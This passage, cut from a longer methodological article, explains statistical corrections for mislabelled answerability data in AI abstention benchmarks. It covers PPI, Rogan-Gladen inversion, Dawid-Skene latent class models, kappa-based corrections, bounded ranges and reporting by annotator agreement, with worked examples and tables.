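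To apply it to abstention, give each question three yes/no values. L is 1 if the label is "unanswerable", T is 1 if the question truly is unanswerable, and A is 1 if the model abstains. Abstention recall is the average of A·T divided by the average of T. Nobody knows T for the whole benchmark, so each part needs its own correction:

numerator = average of A·L over the benchmark + average of A·(T − L) over the audit

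denominator = average of L over the benchmark + average of (T − L) over the audit

For the over-abstention rate, replace L with 1 − L and T with 1 − T throughout.

Models E and F show how this differs from inversion. Of the benchmark's 1,000 questions, 500 are labelled unanswerable, and F abstains on 432 of those. Suppose auditors read 200 random questions and find 10 wrong labels, all on answerable questions marked "unanswerable". F abstained on 9 of the 10, so its corrected numerator is 0.432 − 9/200 = 0.387. The corrected denominator is 0.500 − 10/200 = 0.450, which gives F a recall of 0.387/0.450, or 86%. E abstained on none of the 10, so its numerator stays at 0.407 and its recall is 0.407/0.450, or 90.4%.

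| | E: recall | E: over-abstention | E: gap | F: recall | F: over-abstention | F: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 90.0% | 4.9% | 85.1 points | 86.0% | 12.7% | 73.3 points |
| Measured | 81.4% | 5.0% | 76.4 points | 86.4% | 5.0% | 81.4 points |
| After inversion | 89.9% | 5.0% | 84.9 points | 95.4% | 5.0% | 90.4 points |
| After PPI | 90.4% | 4.5% | 85.9 points | 86.0% | 12.7% | 73.3 points |

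Inversion uses only the number of wrong labels, which is the same for both models. PPI also uses what each model did on the mislabelled questions. It needs no assumption about why the labels are wrong or whether a model repeats the mistakes, because the average error in a random audit differs from the average error in the benchmark only by chance.

F's corrected recall is fairly precise even though it depends on a small number of errors. Its standard error across repeated audits would be about 1 point, compared with 3.3 points for an estimate from the 200 audited questions alone. The labels are right for most questions, so the audit is only needed to estimate a small correction. The improvement is smaller for F's over-abstention rate, where the standard error falls from 2.8 points to 2.1.

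The same approach works for other ratios. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) develops a version for fixed datasets in which auditors choose questions one at a time, and extends it to recall and F1. Each new label yields an unbiased estimate of a simple average, and the quality of the predictions about unread items affects only how noisy the estimates are. The auditors can favour some items over others, as long as every item has a known chance of selection and the calculation gives more weight to those less likely to be selected.

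The argument holds only if auditors know each item's chance of being selected. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), 81% of the items flagged by a statistical screen were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. Anyone who audited only the flagged items and treated them as a random sample would greatly overestimate the error rate. The same applies to the questions that Li and colleagues' four-model screen flagged in AbstentionBench. In simulations reported in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) found that PPI-corrected tests kept their false-positive rates near the intended level when people labelled randomly chosen items, but did worse when the choice depended on the items themselves.

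### Getting more out of the same audit

Plain PPI gives the imperfect labels full weight. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies them by a number λ, both in the benchmark average and in the audit correction. For the share of unanswerable questions, this gives:

s = λ·(average of L over the benchmark) + average of (T − λ·L) over the audit

Setting λ = 1 gives plain PPI, and λ = 0 gives the audit result alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that, in the general formula, any λ fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, even if the predictions are biased. A well-chosen λ reduces the noise in the estimate. When the labels carry little information, the best λ is close to zero, so the estimate relies almost entirely on the audit.

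*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods with a third, the efficient-influence-function estimator. The name comes from a branch of statistics concerned with the smallest variance an estimator can achieve with a large sample. For a yes/no label, the estimator replaces every "unanswerable" label with the share of such labels that the audit confirmed, and every "answerable" label with the share that turned out to be wrong, then averages over all the questions. In the running example, each "unanswerable" label counts as 0.90 of an unanswerable question and each "answerable" label as 0.05.

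Chen and colleagues sketch an extension in which these shares depend on other features of each item. For abstention rates, the obvious feature to add is the model's response. Questions then fall into four groups by label and response, and the audit estimates the share of truly unanswerable questions in each. F abstains on 432 of the questions labelled unanswerable and answers 68. If the audit estimates that 387 of the 432 and 63 of the 68 are truly unanswerable, and that all the "answerable" labels are right, F's recall is 387/(387 + 63), or 86%. Like PPI, this calculation allows for differential error.

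Chen and colleagues proved that, with large samples, the influence-function estimator and optimally tuned PPI++ are equally precise for yes/no data. Plain PPI is less precise than either, and Rogan-Gladen is less precise still. In simulations with 2,000 items and judges of 60% to 80% accuracy, the two best methods typically gave intervals 35% to 55% narrower than plain PPI's. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, Rogan-Gladen's intervals were roughly ten times as wide as the best ones.

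They also estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models on Chatbot Arena, using two judge models and human labels for a tenth of the 414 to 494 comparisons. These are the average widths of the 90% intervals:

| Method | Average width of the interval |
|---|---|
| PPI++, influence function, maximum likelihood | 0.27 to 0.30 |
| Plain PPI | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.76 to 0.96 |

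An interval 0.9 wide is almost useless for a quantity that must lie between 0 and 1. But these judges were poor, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46. Answerability labels are often much more accurate, which narrows the differences between the methods. For labels as accurate as those in the running example and an audit of 200 questions out of 1,000, the variance formulas of Chen and colleagues imply that the Rogan-Gladen interval for the share of unanswerable questions is only about 30% wider than the best one, and the plain PPI interval about 14% wider. With labels this good, PPI's ability to handle differential error is a stronger argument for it than its narrower interval.

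### When the audit comes from somewhere else

Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan-Gladen formula because it can remain unbiased when the share of correct responses differs between the audited data and the data under evaluation. They assume that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. In their simulation, the true accuracy was 50% in the evaluation data and ranged from 25% to 75% in the audited data. Rogan-Gladen remained unbiased, but PPI did not. Their judge had a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, so with 75% accuracy in the audited data, PPI would give an estimate of 60%.

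Answerability labels behave in the same way. Suppose somebody audits the annotators with 95% sensitivity and specificity on a benchmark where half the questions are unanswerable. Both predictive values are 0.95. On the benchmark where only a tenth are unanswerable, the careful model's measured rates were 62.4% and 4.5%. Inverting these rates with the old predictive values gives a recall of 66%. Carrying over the sensitivity and specificity instead, and recalculating v_U and v_A for the new mix, gives the correct 90%.

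The advantage disappears if the annotators' accuracy changes too, for instance because the new paragraphs are longer. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limit for judges, whose behaviour may depend on the length or style of a response. The two papers therefore disagree mostly about data collection. Chen and colleagues assume a random sample of the data under evaluation, and PPI++ is better with such a sample. Benchmark auditors can nearly always draw one, because they have all the questions. Carrying over sensitivity and specificity is a fallback for when they can't relabel any of those questions.

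### One calibration for two models

Rogan-Gladen is attractive for comparing models because it seems to need only one set of human labels. Once researchers know a judge's sensitivity and specificity, they can correct its verdicts on any number of models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, James Fiedler tested this shortcut by comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Fiedler took the true labels from the answer key and used a random third of the questions for calibration.

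Gemma was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen on the biology questions. These are the estimates of its lead, in points, with 95% intervals:

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, calibrated on Qwen only | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, calibrated on each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
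| PPI++, calibrated on each model | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

The shared calibration gave the wrong sign with high confidence, and its error was larger than the uncorrected scores' error. Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct reasoning but only 75% of Gemma's. It marked 69.9% of Gemma's responses as correct. Correcting that figure with Qwen's error rates gave (0.699 + 0.395 − 1)/(0.988 + 0.395 − 1), or about 24%, while Gemma's true accuracy was 76.6%.

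This outcome follows from the method, because when two models share a calibration, the corrected difference between them is the uncorrected difference divided by J. The correction therefore cannot fix a wrong sign and can only make the difference larger. PPI++ does not avoid this problem. Fiedler shows that if PPI++ uses another model's calibration and λ is set to remove the bias, it becomes the Rogan-Gladen formula.

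With separate calibrations, PPI++ got the sign right but overstated Gemma's lead. With Mistral Large as judge, the PPI++ interval excluded the true value. The judges were so inaccurate on Gemma's responses (J of 0.09 and 0.18) that PPI++ must have relied largely on the human-labelled third, which probably happened to favour Gemma.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values before sharing a calibration. In biology, the difference was clearly not zero, so this check would have revealed the problem. In mathematics, the difference was consistent with zero for both judges, and the models were almost tied, with Gemma 0.3 points ahead. The shared calibration still put Gemma behind by 8.9 and 5.7 points, and both intervals excluded a tie. A shared calibration can therefore misrank closely matched models even when the check finds no clear difference in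 J.

The obvious remedy is to calibrate separately for each model, but this takes a lot of work for judges because people have to grade each model's responses. It should take much less work for answerability labels, because whether a question is answerable doesn't depend on which model responds. These papers all study judges, so this is an inference from how the two problems differ. Once auditors have established the true status of 200 questions, we can run any model on them, and its abstentions on the mislabelled ones determine its correction. E and F received different corrections above from the same 200 labels, and a third model would require no further auditing. Because all the models face the same audited questions, part of the chance error also cancels when we compare them.

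The saving has two limits. Search systems that retrieve different documents, like those in Kochergin and Konovalov's experiments, each need their own audit. And if a judge decides whether free-text responses are abstentions, its mistakes can still differ between models, and correcting them requires human labels for each model's responses.

### Impossible estimates and honest intervals

Several of these formulas can return a rate below 0 or above 1. Sherwin's second example keeps the same 110 patients but gives the reference a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.90. The article reports a corrected specificity of 1.00, but its formula gives 1.015. An impossible value can come from chance in a small sample, from borrowed error rates that don't fit, or from errors that aren't independent. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found that impossible values can occur even when the errors are independent,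 so we can't tell the cause from the value alone.

Lee and colleagues cut their intervals off at 0 and 1. That is reasonable for presentation, but a reader who sees "0% over-abstention" should also be told that the calculation gave −0.8% before the cutoff. Plain PPI can also give values below 0 or above 1. The four-group calculation can't, because it only adds up shares that lie between 0 and 1. However, it needs some audited questions in every group.

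Another option is to search only possible values of the failure rate, sensitivity and specificity for the combination that makes the observed data most likely. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) do this in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. They restrict the judge's error rates to ranges estimated from the human-labelled sample, which adds a little bias but reduces noise. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all items alike. Grouping items by the judge's confidence and estimating separately for each group reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. The gains were largest when there were few human labels.

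A corrected rate also needs an interval that includes the uncertainty of the audit. The bootstrap is a convenient way to get one, because it works for rates, gaps and differences between models without a new formula for each. A version of Fiedler's procedure suited to abstention benchmarks would run as follows:

- Draw a new audit sample from the audited questions, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Do the same separately for the unaudited questions.
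- Keep every model's response attached to its question, so that the models still face identical questions.
- Recalculate the corrected rates and the differences between models.
- Repeat thousands of times (Fiedler used 10,000) and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

The bootstrap is unreliable for small samples. Arawjo found that nearly all bootstrap intervals were too narrow with fewer than 100 items, and his software does not apply PPI with fewer than 15 human labels. The bootstrap can also mislead when label errors are rare. If auditors find no errors in 100 "answerable" labels, every resample also contains none, and the interval treats v_A as exactly 1. Yet a true error rate of 3% would produce such a sample about 5% of the time, and it would add 2.6 points to the careful model's measured over-abstention rate. Lee and colleagues reduce this problem in their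 interval formula by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each group of calibration labels.

None of these intervals accounts for mistakes by the auditors. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if the human labels are wrong, a judge's estimated error rates measure its agreement with the human rather than its accuracy. The effect can be considerable for answerability. Suppose that, as with Tran and colleagues' experts, a first reading rejects 10% of the "unanswerable" labels and comparing reasons would lower that to 6%. If 6% is right and the audit stops at the first reading, inversion overcorrects, and the careful model's recall comes out at 94% instead of 90%.

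## What can be corrected when no label can be fully trusted?

An audit works only if the auditors' labels can be treated as correct. Some benchmarks need specialists who are too expensive to hire in sufficient numbers, and specialists also make mistakes, as Tran and colleagues' experts did on their first reading. Without trustworthy labels, researchers can still estimate error rates from how often several fallible labellers agree, or state a plausible range for the error rates and check which conclusions hold across that range.

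### Estimating error rates from agreement alone

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the true answers. In one of its examples, five anaesthetists rated the same patients' fitness for surgery. The method is a latent class model, which treats the true status of each item as hidden. For answerability, the unknowns are the share of unanswerable questions and each labeller's sensitivity and specificity. Fitting the model means finding the values that best reproduce how often each combination of labels occurs.

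The standard version assumes that labellers are conditionally independent, meaning that among questions with the same true status, one labeller's mistake does not make another's more or less likely.

Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, compare the number of unknowns with the number of independent frequencies in the data. With R labellers there are 2R + 1 unknowns. There are 2^R possible combinations of yes/no labels, but because their frequencies must add up to the total, only 2^R − 1 of them can vary independently.

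| Labellers | Unknowns | Free frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |

Two labellers are too few to determine how accurate each one is from their labels alone. Suppose they label 1,000 questions. Both say "unanswerable" on 410 and "answerable" on another 410, and they disagree on the remaining 180, with each saying "unanswerable" on 90. If half the questions are unanswerable, two labellers who are each right 90% of the time would produce these counts. So would a perfect labeller and one who is right 82% of the time, and the counts wouldn't show which was which.

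A third labeller resolves this. Agreement between two labellers beyond chance depends on the product of their J values, and the three pairs give three products, which are enough to compare all three labellers. The frequency of one three-way combination of labels then determines the remaining unknowns. The tested model can be one of the three labellers. Its estimated sensitivity is then a_U and its specificity is 1 − a_A.

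With any number of labellers, the predicted frequencies stay the same if we swap the names of the two statuses and turn every labeller's correct answers into errors and vice versa. Assuming that the labellers are better than chance (J above zero) rules out this swapped solution, but it isn't enough to make majority voting reliable. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) includes a small model that accepted 79% of wrong responses and a slightly larger share of correct ones, so its J was 0.09. A majority vote over its repeated ratings would accept most wrong responses, however many ratings it gave.

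### The steps on a small table

Walter and Irwig use chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three radiologists recorded whether each X-ray showed thickening of the lung's lining. The last three columns give the probability of thickening for each combination of readings, calculated from their counts and published estimates.

| Readers 1, 2, 3 | Men | Start | After one round | Final |
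|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 34 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| yes, yes, no | 12 | 100% | 90% | 95% |
| yes, no, yes | 19 | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| no, yes, yes | 11 | 100% | 90% | 95% |
| yes, no, no | 23 | 0% | 11% | 27% |
| no, yes, no | 59 | 0% | 2% | 6% |
| no, no, yes | 21 | 0% | 10% | 27% |
| no, no, no | 1,513 | 0% | 0.03% | 0.1% |

The calculation alternates between guessing the true statuses and estimating the error rates:

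- Start from the majority vote, which finds thickening in 76 men.
- Treat that as the truth and count each reader's errors. Reader 1 missed 11 of the 76 (14.5%) and raised 23 false alarms among the other 1,616 (1.4%).
- Use these rates to reconsider each combination. They predict that reader 1 alone would say "yes" for 2.6 men with thickening and 21.9 without, so each such man has an 11% chance of having it.
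- Recount, with each man contributing his probability. The total rises to 79.7 men, and reader 1's share of misses to 17.4%.
- Repeat until the numbers stop changing.

This is the EM (expectation-maximisation) algorithm, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure". It estimates that 5.4% of the men have thickening and that the readers miss 23.5%, 35.6% and 25.1% of cases. The majority vote gave lower miss rates of 14.5%, 25.0% and 15.8%, because it counts any case that two readers miss as healthy. Only about 90 men had thickening, so the estimated miss rates are imprecise, with standard errors between 11 and 17 percentage points.

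### Two labellers and two sets of questions

Two labellers are enough to estimate error rates without a trusted label if they both label two sets of items with different shares of positives. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, assume that each test has the same error rates in both populations. That leaves six unknowns, four error rates and two prevalences, which matches the six free frequencies in the data, three from each population.

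Hui and Walter compared two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, in 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium study. Their model estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. An earlier study of 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by culture had found 3.0% and 3.3%, which supports the estimates for missed cases but doesn't check those for false alarms. Hui and Walter consider independence reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. It is less clearly reasonable for two skin tests, and their data could not test the assumption because the model had six unknowns and they had only six frequencies to estimate them from.

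A benchmark's maker could use two subsets with different shares of unanswerable questions, but the labellers would have to be equally accurate on both. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) forms its two populations by grouping items by classifier score. If one group is harder to label, the labellers may not be equally accurate on both.

### When labellers make the same mistake

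Suppose 500 questions are unanswerable and 500 are answerable, but 50 of the answerable ones have an answer buried in a long paragraph. Three labellers treat those 50 exactly as they treat unanswerable questions. Each labeller also makes random mistakes on 5% of questions.

To the labellers, 550 questions look unanswerable and 450 look answerable. The latent class model therefore estimates that 55% are unanswerable and that each labeller has a specificity of 95%, but the true figures are 50% and 86%. The model still fits the data perfectly, because its hidden status now represents "looks unanswerable to these labellers". It would fit equally well with ten labellers who all miss the same answers. Model F, which missed the same buried answers as the annotators, would still wrongly score higher than model E.

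Researchers can sometimes detect errors that labellers partly share. Four labellers give six more independent frequencies than the model has parameters, so researchers can check whether the model predicts the observed combinations of labels. Walter and Irwig warn that this check has little power, and that shared errors can make a labeller who doesn't share them look less accurate. In the X-ray data, reader 2 seems the least accurate, but this may be because readers 1 and 3 made the same mistakes as each other.

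Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, used simulations to measure the effect of wrongly assuming that tests err independently. They generated 1,000 datasets of 500 patients, half of them infected, with results from four similar blood tests and a culture with a specificity of 99%. In one scenario, all four blood tests detected some infected patients more easily than others. A model that assumed independence gave a 95% interval for the culture's specificity that contained the true value in only 8.3% of datasets, compared with 96.9% when the model allowed for these differences between patients.

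The error affected the culture, although it was the most specific test and the independent one. If the culture detects an infection that all four blood tests miss, a model that treats the blood tests as independent of one another will tend to treat the culture's result as a false positive. Such a model could also treat a careful annotator's label as a mistake when it disagrees with the labels from several similar language models.

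Keddie and colleagues recommend allowing for dependence between tests among infected patients even when it is uncertain, because doing so reduced efficiency by at most 2% when the tests were independent. Their most general model, which also allowed for dependence among uninfected patients, failed to converge properly in 3% to 13% of datasets. Treating the culture as perfect was worse than wrongly assuming independence, because the intervals for the blood tests' specificity then never contained the true value.

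### Why language models are risky labellers

Several language models can cheaply supply three or more labels, but they often err on the same items. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, attribute this to shared training data, architectures, prompts and failure modes. They construct a case with three labellers in which a calculation that assumes independence gives the wrong label a probability close to 1, even though it uses each labeller's correct error rates.

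Researchers can express the overlap in labellers' errors as an effective number of labellers, n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ], where ρ is the average correlation between two labellers' errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 items that asked whether one sentence follows from another. This task is close to judging whether a context supports an answer. The effective number was 2.2. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The Dawid-Skene method chose the right label for 70.7% of the items and a majority vote did so for 72.0%, though Dawid-Skene did slightly better on another of the study's four datasets.

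Kohli's reference was the majority view of 100 annotators, so some of these "errors" are disagreements over ambiguous items. But ambiguity doesn't explain the result, because the effective number was still only 2.7 on items where at least 80% of annotators agreed.

Better models still share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses where the better one was known. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from the same company. Combining six leading models with five small open ones gave the equivalent of 3.8 independent judges,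 the highest number on those pairs.

In *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, Egami and Shin (2026) propose a weaker assumption, that the labels are independent only among texts with the same true status and the same observed features, such as length and complexity. They use a numerical representation of the text to capture these features. They also suggest using different model families and randomly varied prompts. For buried answers, a measure of paragraph length might capture much of the shared difficulty, but it would not help with an unmeasured misleading cue.

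### Corrections that use only kappa

Many benchmark papers report only how well their annotators agreed, usually as a kappa coefficient. Kappa is the agreement beyond what chance would produce, divided by the largest possible agreement beyond chance. If two annotators are equally accurate and make independent errors, then:

κ = J²·s(1 − s) / [q(1 − q)]

where s is the true share of unanswerable questions and q the share that each annotator labels unanswerable. If both shares are one half, J is the square root of κ, and so is the attenuation factor for either annotator's labels. A kappa of 0.81 implies a factor of 0.90. On the balanced benchmark described earlier, where the annotators were right 95% of the time, dividing the careful model's measured gap of 77.4 points by 0.90 gives the true 86 points.

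Kappa depends on the share of unanswerable questions as well as on annotator accuracy, so the same value can mean different things on different benchmarks. If the same annotators label a set in which only a tenth of the questions are unanswerable, kappa drops to 0.61 even though their accuracy hasn't changed. Walter and Irwig prefer estimating error rates directly for this reason.

Shared errors make the correction too small. Any two of the labellers fooled by the buried answers would also have a kappa of 0.81, which again gives an estimated factor of 0.90, but the true factor is 0.82. Legitimate disagreement over ambiguous questions has the opposite effect, because it lowers kappa and makes the labels look worse than they are. A published label may also come from a vote or discussion, and the kappa between individual annotators doesn't measure its accuracy.

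Omurtag and Fenton (2012), in *Assessing Diagnostic Tests*, use kappa to correct for disagreement among the doctors who interpret a test. They assume that errors are independent, that each interpreter's sensitivity equals their specificity, and that the prevalence and the accuracy of the reference test are known. They applied the method to recordings of brain activity that specialists had read without patient information, and used readings made with that information as the reference. As the assumed accuracy of the reference fell from perfect to 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, the estimated specificity of the blinded readings rose from 64% to 81%, while their estimated sensitivity stayed between 97% and 99%. The specificity therefore could not be determined from kappa without assuming how accurate the reference was.

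### Reporting a range

Rather than commit to one assumption, researchers can choose a plausible range for v_U and v_A and calculate the corrected rates throughout it. Take the careful model, with measured abstention rates of 81.4% and 8.3% on questions labelled unanswerable and answerable, and the overconfident model, with 36.2% and 3.9%. Suppose that v_U lies between 0.85 and 0.95 and v_A between 0.93 and 0.98. The corrected rates rise or fall steadily as either value changes, so the extremes are at the corners of the range:

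| v_U | v_A | Careful: recall | Careful: over-abstention | Careful: gap | Overconfident: recall | Overconfident: over-abstention | Overconfident: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.93 | 95.5% | 1.7% | 93.7 points | 42.4% | 1.0% | 41.4 points |
| 0.85 | 0.98 | 94.6% | 6.5% | 88.1 points | 42.0% | 3.1% | 38.9 points |
| 0.95 | 0.93 | 85.6% | 2.5% | 83.1 points | 38.0% | 1.3% | 36.7 points |
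| 0.95 | 0.98 | 85.3% | 6.7% | 78.6 points | 37.9% | 3.2% | 34.7 points |

The careful model has higher recall, a larger gap and more over-abstention throughout. Its over-abstention ranges from 1.7% to 6.7%, and the other model's ranges from 1.0% to 3.2%. The overlap doesn't make their order uncertain, because both models are scored on the same labels and so must be compared at the same v_U and v_A.

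However, the models' order by over-abstention depends on the exact values of v_U and v_A. With v_U at 0.85 and v_A at 0.915, the careful model would over-abstain on 0.2% of questions and the overconfident one on 0.3%. If v_A were 0.90, the careful model's corrected rate would be negative for every v_U in this range, which is impossible. If the errors are random, the careful model's results are therefore evidence against a v_A that low.

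The labels can't establish whether model A or model B over-abstains more often. Inversion reversed their measured order when v_A was 0.95. If v_A is 0.99 and all the "unanswerable" labels are correct, the measured order stands, with corrected rates of 5.8% for A and 5.1% for B. A report should therefore leave the two unranked on this measure.

These calculations assume non-differential errors, but we can drop that assumption and consider every possible placement of the wrong labels. Suppose there are 1,000 questions with each label, v_U is 0.90 and v_A is 0.95. The careful model abstains on 814 of the questions labelled unanswerable, and between 0 and 100 of those abstentions might be on mislabelled questions. Among the questions labelled answerable, between 0 and 50 of its 83 abstentions might be correct. Its true recall is therefore between 714/950 and 864/950, or 75% and 91%, and its gap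 is between 58 and 88 points. The overconfident model's gap is between 14 and 42 points, so the careful model is ahead even in the worst case. F's lead over E is not certain under this test, because with 50 wrong labels among the 500 marked "unanswerable", E's recall could be from 79% to 90% and F's from 85% to 96%.

Limits on labellers' error rates have to come from outside the labels. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove that if language models' errors can depend on each other in any way, their labels alone are compatible with any share of positives from 0% to 100%. The models might give the same pattern of answers whatever the truth is, however many models are used. Limits on the error rates narrow this range. For example, if a labeller marks half the questions unanswerable and has a sensitivity and specificity of at least 0.90, the true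 share of unanswerable questions must be between (0.50 + 0.90 − 1)/0.90 and 0.50/0.90, or 44% and 56%. In an application to toxic text, recording which of three models labelled a text toxic, and using limits for each model, roughly halved the width of the range compared with counting votes.

### Choosing the best estimate within the limits

Shen and colleagues use constrained maximum likelihood, a search that also puts limits on a judge's error rates but returns a single estimate. Whenever a step takes a rate outside its limits, the method moves it back to the nearest allowed value.

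When the limits come from a human-labelled sample, they are intervals that contain each rate with 75% probability, so they narrow as human labels accumulate. For example, if a judge caught 18 of 20 confirmed failures, the limits on its sensitivity would be about 0.78 and 0.94.

The method also accepts limits from other sources, so it can be used when a benchmark has no trusted labels, but these limits may be wrong. Shen and colleagues analysed the simplest case, in which the judge's rates are fixed at slightly incorrect values. More data reduces the random noise in the estimate but not the bias, so the constraint helps in small samples but eventually does harm as the sample grows. When failures are rare, an error in the false-positive rate does more damage than an equal error in sensitivity. For a benchmark with few unanswerable questions, the most important limit to get right is therefore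 on how often the label marks answerable questions unanswerable.

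## Should results be reported separately for questions on which annotators agree?

Benchmark makers can show which results depend on doubtful labels without estimating how many labels are wrong. They collect several independent labels for each question and group the questions by how much the annotators agreed. These groups are called agreement strata. For every metric, they then report the overall figure and the figure for each stratum, along with the number of questions in each stratum.

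Suppose five annotators label each of 1,000 questions, and the majority decides the label. In this invented example, half the questions in every stratum carry the label "unanswerable":

| Annotators' votes | Questions | G: recall | G: over-abstention | G: gap | H: recall | H: over-abstention | H: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 700 | 92% | 4% | 88 points | 90% | 4% | 86 points |
| 4–1 | 200 | 75% | 15% | 60 points | 85% | 10% | 75 points |
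| 3–2 | 100 | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
| All | 1,000 | 85.4% | 9.8% | 75.6 points | 88.0% | 7.8% | 80.2 points |

Model H leads by 4.6 points overall, but model G is slightly ahead on the unanimous questions. H's lead comes entirely from the 300 questions on which at least one annotator dissented. That lead is a good reason to prefer H if the majority was usually right about those questions, but not much of one if the disputed labels are close to arbitrary. Readers who saw only the overall scores in the bottom row would not know that the choice between the models depends on this judgment.

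### Why unanimous labels are usually better

If each of the five annotators is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority label is wrong on one in ten of the questions that split 3–2, about one in 700 of those that split 4–1, and almost none of the unanimous ones.

Real majorities are less reliable than that. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 new labels for each of about 3,100 sentence pairs on which only three of five annotators had chosen the majority label. Annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another. The new majority label differed from the old one for 25% of the pairs from one dataset and 32% of those from another. In one pair, the first sentence describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the second says she is listening to music. Three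 of the original five annotators said that the second follows from the first, but 93 of the new 100 said that it might or might not be true.

*CompOrca* (2026) compares split and unanimous votes from an automatic judge, which voted five times on whether each reply had complied with a request. People then labelled 450 of the examples without seeing the votes. Unanimous verdicts matched the human label 97.2% of the time, after weighting to the proportions of the full collection. A majority verdict of "compliant" matched the human label only 45% of the time when one of the five votes was for "noncompliant", and 39% of the time when two were, so "noncompliant" would have been right more often in both cases.

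Separate reporting can also show that a conclusion does not depend on the uncertain labels. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) tests whether models write correct bibliography entries, using a language model to judge the fields that simple text matching cannot settle. Restricting the test to the 94.1% of fields that need no judge raised every model's accuracy but did not change the models' ranking.

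### Unanimous annotators can all be wrong

Annotators can all agree on a label that is wrong. Asai and Choi (2020), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, reread 450 questions from Natural Questions and 350 from TyDi QA, a similar dataset with questions from native speakers of 11 languages. Every annotator had found no answer to these questions on the accompanying Wikipedia page, but 35 of the Natural Questions pages (8%, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 11%) and 25 of the TyDi QA pages (7%) did contain one.

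Missed answers were more common when annotators had to skim long documents. A Natural Questions page has 131 paragraphs on average, and if one annotator overlooks a sentence in the middle, others probably will too. The error rate is about the same as the 7% in SQuAD 2.0, where a single crowdworker decided each label but the text was only one paragraph long. Requiring unanimity may still have removed many errors, but Asai and Choi did not reread the disputed questions, so the number can't be calculated from their figures.

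The TyDi QA figures range from 1% in Korean to 18% in Bengali. Each language had one reader and only 50 or 100 questions, so some of that spread probably comes from differences between the readers.

Other unanimous labels were right only if the model must answer using only the text provided. For 46 of the TyDi QA questions, the answer was in a table or information box that the dataset omits from the page. Many more questions came with the wrong page but had an answer elsewhere on the web.

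The errors that remain when annotators agree unanimously are also likely to be differential, because an answer that five people overlook is hard for a model to find too. The question-answering system that Asai and Choi tested correctly classified 82.5% of all Natural Questions items as answerable or not. On the 35 items where annotators had missed an answer, it made the same mistake about half the time. On the rest of those 35, it predicted that there was an answer, which the scoring counted as an error even when the system had found the right one.

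### Unanimous questions are a different test

Restricting a benchmark to unanimous questions changes both its labels and its difficulty. Three studies report model scores by level of human agreement, but none measured abstention. Nie and colleagues compared nine models across levels of agreement among their 100 annotators. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 language models and three people classify texts from 14 political science studies. They compared each model with one person at a time and divided the texts by whether the other two people agreed. *A doctrine-grounded visual question answering dataset for Tactical Combat Casualty Care* (2026) compares five models' scores on images of battlefield first aid, grouped by whether two physicians accepted the label.

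| Study | Measure | Annotators agree | Annotators disagree or object |
|---|---|---|---|
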